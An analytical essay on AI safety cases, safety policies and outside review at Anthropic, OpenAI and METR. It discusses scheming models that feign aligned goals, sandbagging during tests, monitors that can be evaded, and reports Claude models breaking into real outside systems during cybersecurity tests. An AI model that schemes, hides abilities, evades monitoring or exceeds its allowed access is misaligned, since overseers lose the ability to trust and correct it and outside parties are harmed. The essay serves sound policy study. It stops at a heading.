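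Only the first has well-established methods behind it, and current safety frameworks mostly rely on it.

### A case that a model can't help a novice make a weapon

Amazon's threshold is a useful starting point for an example. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses it if its expert-level, interactive instruction adds materially to public tools and research, in a way that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A developer making an inability case has to argue that its model does no such thing. Here is a short version, invented for illustration and limited to biological weapons:

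| Part | What the developer writes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case covers this model, used through the company's own services, for one year | Someone steals the weights, or new tools make the model more capable within the year |
| Objective | A novice with the model is not materially more likely to succeed than one with only the internet | Nobody has defined "materially", and trained biologists fall outside the claim |
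| Argument | Every route to a weapon needs long, skilled laboratory work, and the model doesn't help novices do it | A novice finds a route around that work or pays someone else to do it |
| Evidence | In a laboratory trial, volunteers with the model did no better than volunteers without it | The trial was too small, or its volunteers less determined than an attacker |
| Assumption | Testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | The model held back, or attackers find better ways to use it |

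If a project needs every one of its stages, the developer only has to show that one stage stays out of reach, and can concede that the model helps with the others. The argument then depends heavily on the threat experts who say that no route avoids the difficult stage.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the fourth row. In the study, 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone and without instruction on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

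So few people finished that the result gives a developer limited reassurance. The trial is compatible with anything between AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI raising it 2.6-fold. If "materially" means doubling a novice's chances, the trial doesn't rule that out. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and when the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, again with wide uncertainty. This evidence doesn't demonstrate danger, so work continues under an "if" rule, but it leaves a gap in the developer's case under an "unless" rule.

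The evidence also goes out of date. Chat logs showed that the models often gave volunteers the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, but a later model may not have this weakness.

The last row has more serious problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology tasks to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. On three of four tests, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. This matters for a safety case because a trial with novices may understate what a more practised user could do.

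The two studies are consistent. Models of that period helped a lot with problems on a screen but, as far as anyone could measure, little with laboratory work. The developer's argument holds only as long as laboratory work remains the obstacle.

Suppose that all five rows must hold and that each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. The whole case then has only a 77% chance of holding. If the risk is 1 in 200,000 when the case is sound and 1 in 1,000 when it is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 4,300, almost entirely because the case might be flawed. To get below a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure that the case is sound. Meeting a very low limit therefore depends mostly on how much the developer can trust its own reasoning.

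### When the model does have the ability

Once a model can help a novice cause harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument from start to finish.

The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and gives it a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long the team needs for each answer and adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. It then estimates how much time novices with under $30,000 would spend on an attempt, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help saves, novices gain little from trying. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct any rise in risk within a set period, one month in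 the example, before the risk reaches the limit.

The weak points can be checked. The red team has to be at least as skilled and motivated as real attackers, the test requests have to resemble real ones, and the model has to behave in the test as it does in use. There is some reason to doubt safeguards in general. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information out of models despite their safeguards. The study used test questions rather than a plan for an attack, so the figure is weaker evidence about the protections that companies reserve for the worst requests.

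A less obvious weakness is that the case still contains an inability argument. The case's first supporting claim is that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along the one route the developer studied. The developer therefore has to show that the model cannot add to the risk through any other route or by helping any more skilled attacker, and the red team's results don't help show this.

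### Two criticisms from 2026

Feakins and colleagues think that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the case with the first design and update it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers tend to describe the case as a document that a developer writes when it wants to release a finished model, to explain why testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. Their field uses the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision already made.

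For a model that might help with weapons, they would have the developer start with the training data, the source of the model's dangerous knowledge. The developer would record why it couldn't remove all of that knowledge, what it did to reduce the remaining danger, and who accepted the risk that was left. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting during development, so the criticism applies more to how people have used their proposal than to the proposal itself. Timing matters for the burden of proof because a developer that makes its case early can cancel a training run before paying for it.

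The other criticism concerns the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent people can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A claim that a model has no hidden objective or catastrophic ability is fragile if it rests only on tests of behaviour. Critics who have to prove danger can use such tests because they need evidence that something is present, but reversing the burden means the developer has to prove an absence. That doesn't make the reversal wrong, but the developer will need more than the tests it now runs.

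### What companies have promised to show

Anthropic's earlier policy called for an affirmative case for models below its thresholds, and another for models above the automated AI research threshold. The second case concerned models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic expected it to be "strong" and to come with accountability for the reasoning and the implementation. By February 2026, Anthropic described this as a requirement to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

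A developer can identify risks and explain its mitigations without showing that the remaining risk is small. In the general commitment in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a dangerous model unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". This set a standard for the remaining risk but gave no figure for "acceptable".

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is the nearest thing to a finished case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

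Since version 3.0, Anthropic has organised its recommendations for the whole industry around what it calls a strong argument. For each threshold, the policy states what a developer should have to argue and, separately, what Anthropic itself plans to do. In version 3.4 they compare as follows:

| Threshold | What any developer should argue | What Anthropic says of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Expects to meet the standard, without a guarantee |
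| Help with novel weapons | The same for well-funded teams | Will extend its existing protections to more uses |
| AI systems with access to sensitive assets | They won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Expects to meet the standard, without a guarantee |
| Automated AI research | Neither users backed by leading states, nor the company's own insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause catastrophe | Lists security, monitoring and testing projects, without a guarantee |

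The standard gets harder to meet further down the table. For automated research, the developer would have to account even for a chief executive who wants to misuse the model. Anthropic expects to meet the standard in the first and third rows but makes no such prediction for the other two, where the danger is greater.

Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations, because the overall risk depends on what its competitors do. If it has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will still delay work until it has a strong argument. It has also promised to match its competitors if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, so it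 doesn't have to wait if it is unsure how far behind they are.

The policy's binding requirements now mostly impose a burden of production. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the explanation is weak, the policy doesn't require it to stop.

The word "strong" also has no numerical definition. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It argues that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests or safeguards future models will need. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. A drafter could keep the flexibility about methods and still fix the standard, for example by requiring the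 developer to state the highest risk it will accept and how confident it is that the actual risk is lower.

### Advocates writing their own cases

A developer writes a safety case because it wants to proceed, so it has a strong incentive to overlook flaws. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries say safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Most practitioners think the method works, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

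Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers also read a risk case, a second document written to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that the idea would fail for AI, though the ministry's reasons are worth checking. Anthropic has adopted a mild form of it by promising to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds.

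Every party that carries a burden of proof is an advocate. Courts handle this by letting an opponent respond and having someone else decide, so the objection is more about who reviews the case than who writes it. A written argument also gives a reviewer something to challenge. METR could find the gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research because Anthropic had published the argument and not just test scores.

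Ryan Greenblatt has a different complaint. He thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report this complaint, reply that a developer who does a safety case properly uses it to collect evidence about risk as the work goes on. That is true if the case starts early and its writers are free to conclude that the system is unsafe, but Greenblatt's complaint holds for a case written in the last week before a release.

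### Whether anyone can make the case for a very capable model

Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, and wrote in 2024 that there was much less scientific understanding of how to support any other kind. One safety researcher has since estimated that, if a company builds the first AI to outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work within four years, leading companies have less than a 20% chance of making an adequate safety case for such a system. The case would have to be thorough, open to audit, and strong enough to keep the total risk of an existential catastrophe from the company below roughly 0.25% over its lifetime.

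The forecast rests on two difficulties. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states, which the researcher thinks no company could do in that time without crippling its own work. It would also have to show that the model isn't scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which the researcher considers only about 15% likely, there would still be roughly a 3% chance of scheming. The company would then need to cut the risk a further twelvefold, to 0.25%, for example by restricting and monitoring the model so closely that it could do little harm even if it were scheming. The researcher sees perhaps a 40% chance that such controls couldn't reduce the risk even tenfold on terms a competing company would accept.

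On optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could add the equivalent of six years of safety research, but five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need their own safety cases.

These are one person's estimates, and they depend on the risk target. The same researcher finds a case for a 5% risk more feasible, though still difficult because of the security problem. Under the rule p < B/(B + H), a 0.25% limit makes sense if the harm is about 400 times the gain from going ahead now, and a 5% limit makes sense if it is 19 times the gain. A ratio of 19 is hard to defend when the harm is the end of humanity, unless rivals would cause most of that risk anyway.

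### If the demand amounts to a ban

A rule that requires a safety case stops the work if nobody can make one. Karnofsky raised this objection to Wasil in 2023, but some supporters of safety cases accept that result. Buhl and colleagues write that developers shouldn't deploy sufficiently advanced systems until it is possible to make an adequate case for them, and they would keep the requirement even while no method exists. The voluntary risk framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents catastrophic risks, until people can manage them. Wasil and colleagues quote this advice, strongly agree with it, and would like a regulator to enforce it.

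The researcher behind the 20% forecast disagrees, at least about companies acting alone. A careful company that stopped would lose the chance to use its own systems to reduce the dangers that less careful companies create, and none is likely to stop anyway. This argument is much weaker against a rule that binds every developer, because no rival would pull ahead. The researcher doubts that governments will impose such a rule in time, but people who think the rule would be right can accept that political forecast and still campaign for it.

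The rule would also leave much AI work unaffected. A developer can make an inability case for a weak model with fairly little work, so the ban applies only to systems near or over a threshold. For some of those, the developer can narrow the claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing cases for specific applications when a case for general release isn't possible, and Raman and colleagues hope that the requirement would encourage companies to release models in phases. A company that can't show that its model is safe for the public to use might be able to show that it is safe for 200 vetted biologists with monitored accounts. Narrowing the claim works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that schemes could do the most damage inside the company that built it, where its users are the developer's own staff.

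## Who gathers the evidence and who decides whether it is enough

A developer that has to prove its model safe will rarely fail if it also decides whether the proof is good enough. Courts avoid this problem by having different people produce the evidence, challenge it and rule on it. In AI, the developer almost always produces the evidence. Someone else could challenge it and rule on it, but few policies provide for that.

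Suppose a policy allows a release only if the chance of danger is below 1%. The company's executives read the evidence and put the chance at 0.5%, while outside experts read the same evidence and put it at 4%. If the executives decide, the company releases the model, even though it carries the burden of proof and the standard is strict.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other staff, usually joined by trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train and release. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve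 the report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models and is one of the people staff can report breaches to. If a report concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object but can't overrule anyone.

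OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework divides the work similarly. Staff run the tests, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also uses outside experts for some of its deeper tests, although Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic stays in-house.

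| Role | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | Anthropic's experts | OpenAI's staff, sometimes with outside experts |
| Challenges it | Other staff, usually some trusted outsiders, and a formal outside reviewer in some cases | The in-house Safety Advisory Group |
| Rules on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
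| Checks the ruling | The board and the trust, whose approval the policy requires only when marginal risk plays a major role | The board and its safety committee |

Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if it has concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare the second condition met, but the first depends on the company's own finding. A heavily redacted report therefore needs no outside review if the company finds that the model falls just below the threshold.

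Two governance researchers, Williams and Freund, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic had argued that no well-established organisations existed to do outside reviews. Williams and Freund replied that it could have promised to work with such organisations, which would have encouraged people to set them up. In April 2026 Anthropic partly addressed the problem by giving the trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

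The rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its success must not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information. But Anthropic sends its report to the board only after the chief executive and the officer have decided. It sends the report to reviewers within a week after that and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the company may have been selling the model for months.

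### METR's review of October 2026

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The assessment covered the models the company had in mid-July, including one it had not released. The argument relied on several claims, among them that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed. The report included a review of the assessment by Claude, although the assessment was about whether Claude models could be trusted.

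Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had seen more a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and its staff answered questions.

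Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models. This inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

They judged the Risk Report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A low estimate from such methods is weak evidence, because Anthropic might have reached a similar estimate for a more dangerous model.

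Anthropic had also withheld some examples from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may not have withheld them to look safer, since an example of failed monitoring may also teach an attacker how to evade it. But people who read only the public report could not have corrected for the missing evidence.

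Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't tell how many others it has stopped. METR expects different terms in the future.

The reviewers' verdict would lead to different decisions under different rules:

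| Rule | What follows |
|---|---|
| Stop only if somebody shows that the risk is high | Work continues, because the review doesn't show this |
| Continue if the risk is probably low | Work continues, on METR's best guess |
| Continue only if the developer shows with high confidence that the risk is low | Work waits for a better argument |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | The chief executive and the officer decide, and no consequence follows automatically from the review |

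Under the third rule, Anthropic might not have had to wait long. The reviewers had their own reason to think the risk was low, and the company could have written a narrower case based on the limits of its models' abilities. It would then have had to demonstrate those limits convincingly and show that the models weren't hiding abilities. METR had reached a similar verdict on the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, accepting its conclusion but not its argument.

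### More access, less to publish

Anthropic let METR see much more for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gave METR's staff data on training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's statement.

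According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold also depends on a doubling, so the range includes both models that have crossed it and models that haven't. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that "dramatic acceleration", the phrase in Anthropic's policy, seemed to have happened already.

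Under version 3.4, neither opinion changes the models' status, because a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic determines that it has. That determination would also require outside review of a heavily redacted report. Anthropic can therefore avoid mandatory review by not making the determination, even when its reviewers think it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold. In this case Anthropic invited the review anyway. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

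Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

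The second reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk METR was measuring. But keeping the evidence hidden means the public has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, and METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

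Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had described what METR was aiming for in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks people have been too quick to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify. She would rather have outside groups investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists elsewhere can reach their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. Outsiders would then take on part of the burden of production, but the burden of proof can stay with the company, provided that somebody treats gaps in the evidence as counting against the company.

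### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun.

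Placing evaluators inside the company removes two weaknesses of METR's October review, which came after the decisions and relied on a document the company had written. An evaluator inside the company can examine a training run while it is happening and ask for records that the company left out of its reports. But the tasks on Amodei's list, such as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, are all ways of producing and challenging evidence. The list doesn't include the power to halt a run or a release.

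Even reviewers without that power can change what a company finds. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it only because it was preparing to show its records to somebody else. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

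Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No". Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude family members, partners and housemates of its employees, but don't mention friends or office neighbours.

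Money is a smaller problem. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it model access and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. Gyges counts the tokens as income because they are worth a lot of money.

A reviewer's dependence on the company weakens its approvals more than its objections. Suppose that 20% of risk reports are inadequate. An independent reviewer objects to 80% of the inadequate ones, while a reviewer who is afraid of losing access objects to only 40%, and neither ever objects to a sound report. If the independent reviewer doesn't object, the chance that the report is inadequate falls to 4/84, or about 5%. If the fearful reviewer doesn't object, the chance is still 12/92, or 13%. An objection from either one means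 the report is inadequate. So METR's ties to the industry are a reason to discount its agreement that risk was low, but hardly a reason to discount its finding that Anthropic's argument was inadequate.

### The auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, to empower an internal team that checks the monitoring, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to name an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor or evaluator and sees that problems are fixed. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the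 companies would have their safety teams and auditors in place by December 31.

The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* limits the auditor's task to "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is narrower than asking whether a model is safe enough. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of sabotage attempts and it catches half, the auditor can report that it is operating as intended without saying whether half is enough.

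The companies also choose the standard. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and the companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due.

An auditor under the Accord reports to the board committee and has no stated power to stop a release. The committee has more influence, since it must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but its members are directors of the same company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description of who decides, though the auditors do add outside scrutiny at companies that had no regular outside challenge.

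| Reviewer | What it may examine | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reviewer under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, with almost no redactions | No, it publishes comments after the decision |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Practices, incidents, models and training processes, with employee-like access | Amodei's commitment gives them no such power |
| Auditors under the Accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No, they report to a board committee |

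### Should the company be the judge?

Companies have three fair arguments for keeping the decision. Their staff know the models best and have watched them work on problems that no outside test covers. Some of the evidence is dangerous or valuable enough that few people should see it. Outside review is also slow. METR's two reviews of the August Risk Report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date of the models they covered. If Anthropic had needed to wait that long each time, it would have released at most about three models a year.

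A company also sometimes decides against its own interest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a reply to a critic in which Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He also recalled arguing that the government should have the power to block releases, which suggests that he doesn't think the company's judgement is enough either.

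The expertise and secrecy arguments support letting the company produce the evidence and only a few people see all of it. They don't show that an executive must decide whether that evidence is enough. METR read Anthropic's confidential material, understood it well enough to find its weaknesses, and published its conclusions without revealing the secrets. Speed is a better argument for having an executive decide, but it would be considerably weaker if evaluators were already inside the company when a training run started.

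A company that judges its own evidence has a clear conflict of interest. METR's November findings came out two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the executives who had to decide whether a threshold had been crossed had a great deal to lose from saying yes. People inside the companies have also lost confidence in how they decide. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned in protest. Robinson thinks the companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that culture matters more than particular rules. If he is right, outside judges would solve only part of the problem, because careless staff would still be producing the evidence.

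Even if a company insists on deciding for itself whether the evidence is enough, its policy can give weight to an adverse outside review. The policy could require that, when the reviewer finds the company's argument inadequate, the next release wait until the company has responded publicly and its board has voted to proceed. The reviewer would need a fixed deadline, because otherwise a slow review could block the release indefinitely. The policy also needs to specify in advance whether a release may go ahead if the reviewer misses that deadline.

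## Whether the company can drop or loosen the commitment

Some scaling policies let a company weaken its safeguards when rivals are careless, and a company can always amend a voluntary policy. A strict burden of proof means little if the company can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. A reader therefore has to check what the company must show before it loosens or drops the commitment, and what happens if it can't show it.

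### When a rival is careless

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it could envisage loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

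In the same document, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, and explained in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A year later, version 2.0 restored the exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the U.S. government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government first. The rest of the policy remained strict. If Anthropic couldn't provide the security a model required, it would stop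 training models as capable as that one, and if no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the model's weights.

Anthropic justified its competitor clause on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation. This is true of some dangers but not others. A terrorist who can already use a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model adds to the risk. If two companies each build a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 1.99%, so the second company adds almost as much risk as the first. A competitor clause should therefore name the dangers it covers, but Anthropic's applied to all of them.

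OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A suspicion about a rival isn't enough, so if OpenAI is unsure, its safeguards stay in place. The clause is weak in that OpenAI does the confirming itself, and it takes little to be more protective than a company with no safeguards. OpenAI may also change the clause in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

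### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, it argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

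The old clause would have required Anthropic to identify a reckless rival before lowering its safeguards, but the company dropped the promise without identifying one.

The announcement also gave as reasons that governments had moved slowly and political opinion had turned against regulation. Anthropic doubted, too, that one company could meet the requirements it had envisaged for its most capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

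Williams and Freund describe the change as a new baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them only with evidence that its competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if there is evidence that its competitors have done so or that it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, but security against theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

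Anthropic partly replaced the promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The company will report whether it meets them, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. Missing a goal may embarrass the company but doesn't delay a model.

### Delay only with clear evidence

An appendix to the new policy still contains two promises to delay. Under the first, Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument if it has, or will imminently have, a model over the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one.

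If Anthropic is unsure whether it has a lead, it may carry on. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

Clear evidence is harder to find when there are more rivals. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of soon building such a model. The chance that none of them will is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. Anthropic would probably be ahead, but a 59% chance isn't clear evidence. To be 95% sure that none of the five will build one soon, Anthropic would need to put the chance for each at about 1%.

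The duty is also easier to end than to start. The delay starts only if there is clear evidence of a lead, but it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rumour about a competitor's new model might therefore be enough to end it.

The second promise, to match competitors' protections, applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue that the model is safe. It therefore does not apply if one competitor is careless or reveals too little for anyone to tell whether it is.

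Neither duty applies when a rival is close behind and nobody outside it knows how careful it is, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise for cases where a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If every leading company adopted the second duty, none could fall behind once they had all shown that their models were safe. But if none had shown it, none would have to go first. The clause could therefore help maintain careful practice across the industry, but it can't start it. Anthropic claims little more than this, saying it hopes the commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers prioritise safety and make their efforts visible.

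Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor would soon have such a model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, objected to rules of this kind because a company knows so little about its rivals that it might have to make a very costly pause that nobody, inside or outside the company, thought was a good idea. That is a real risk, but under the chosen wording Anthropic may go ahead with a dangerous model when it is in fact far enough ahead to wait.

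| Clause | What the company must establish about rivals | If it is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic 2.0 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | A rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards stay |
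| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, when ahead | No rival will soon have a model over the threshold | Work continues |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, when rivals are careful | Every rival with such a model can argue that it is safe | Work continues |

### Amending the rule before it applies

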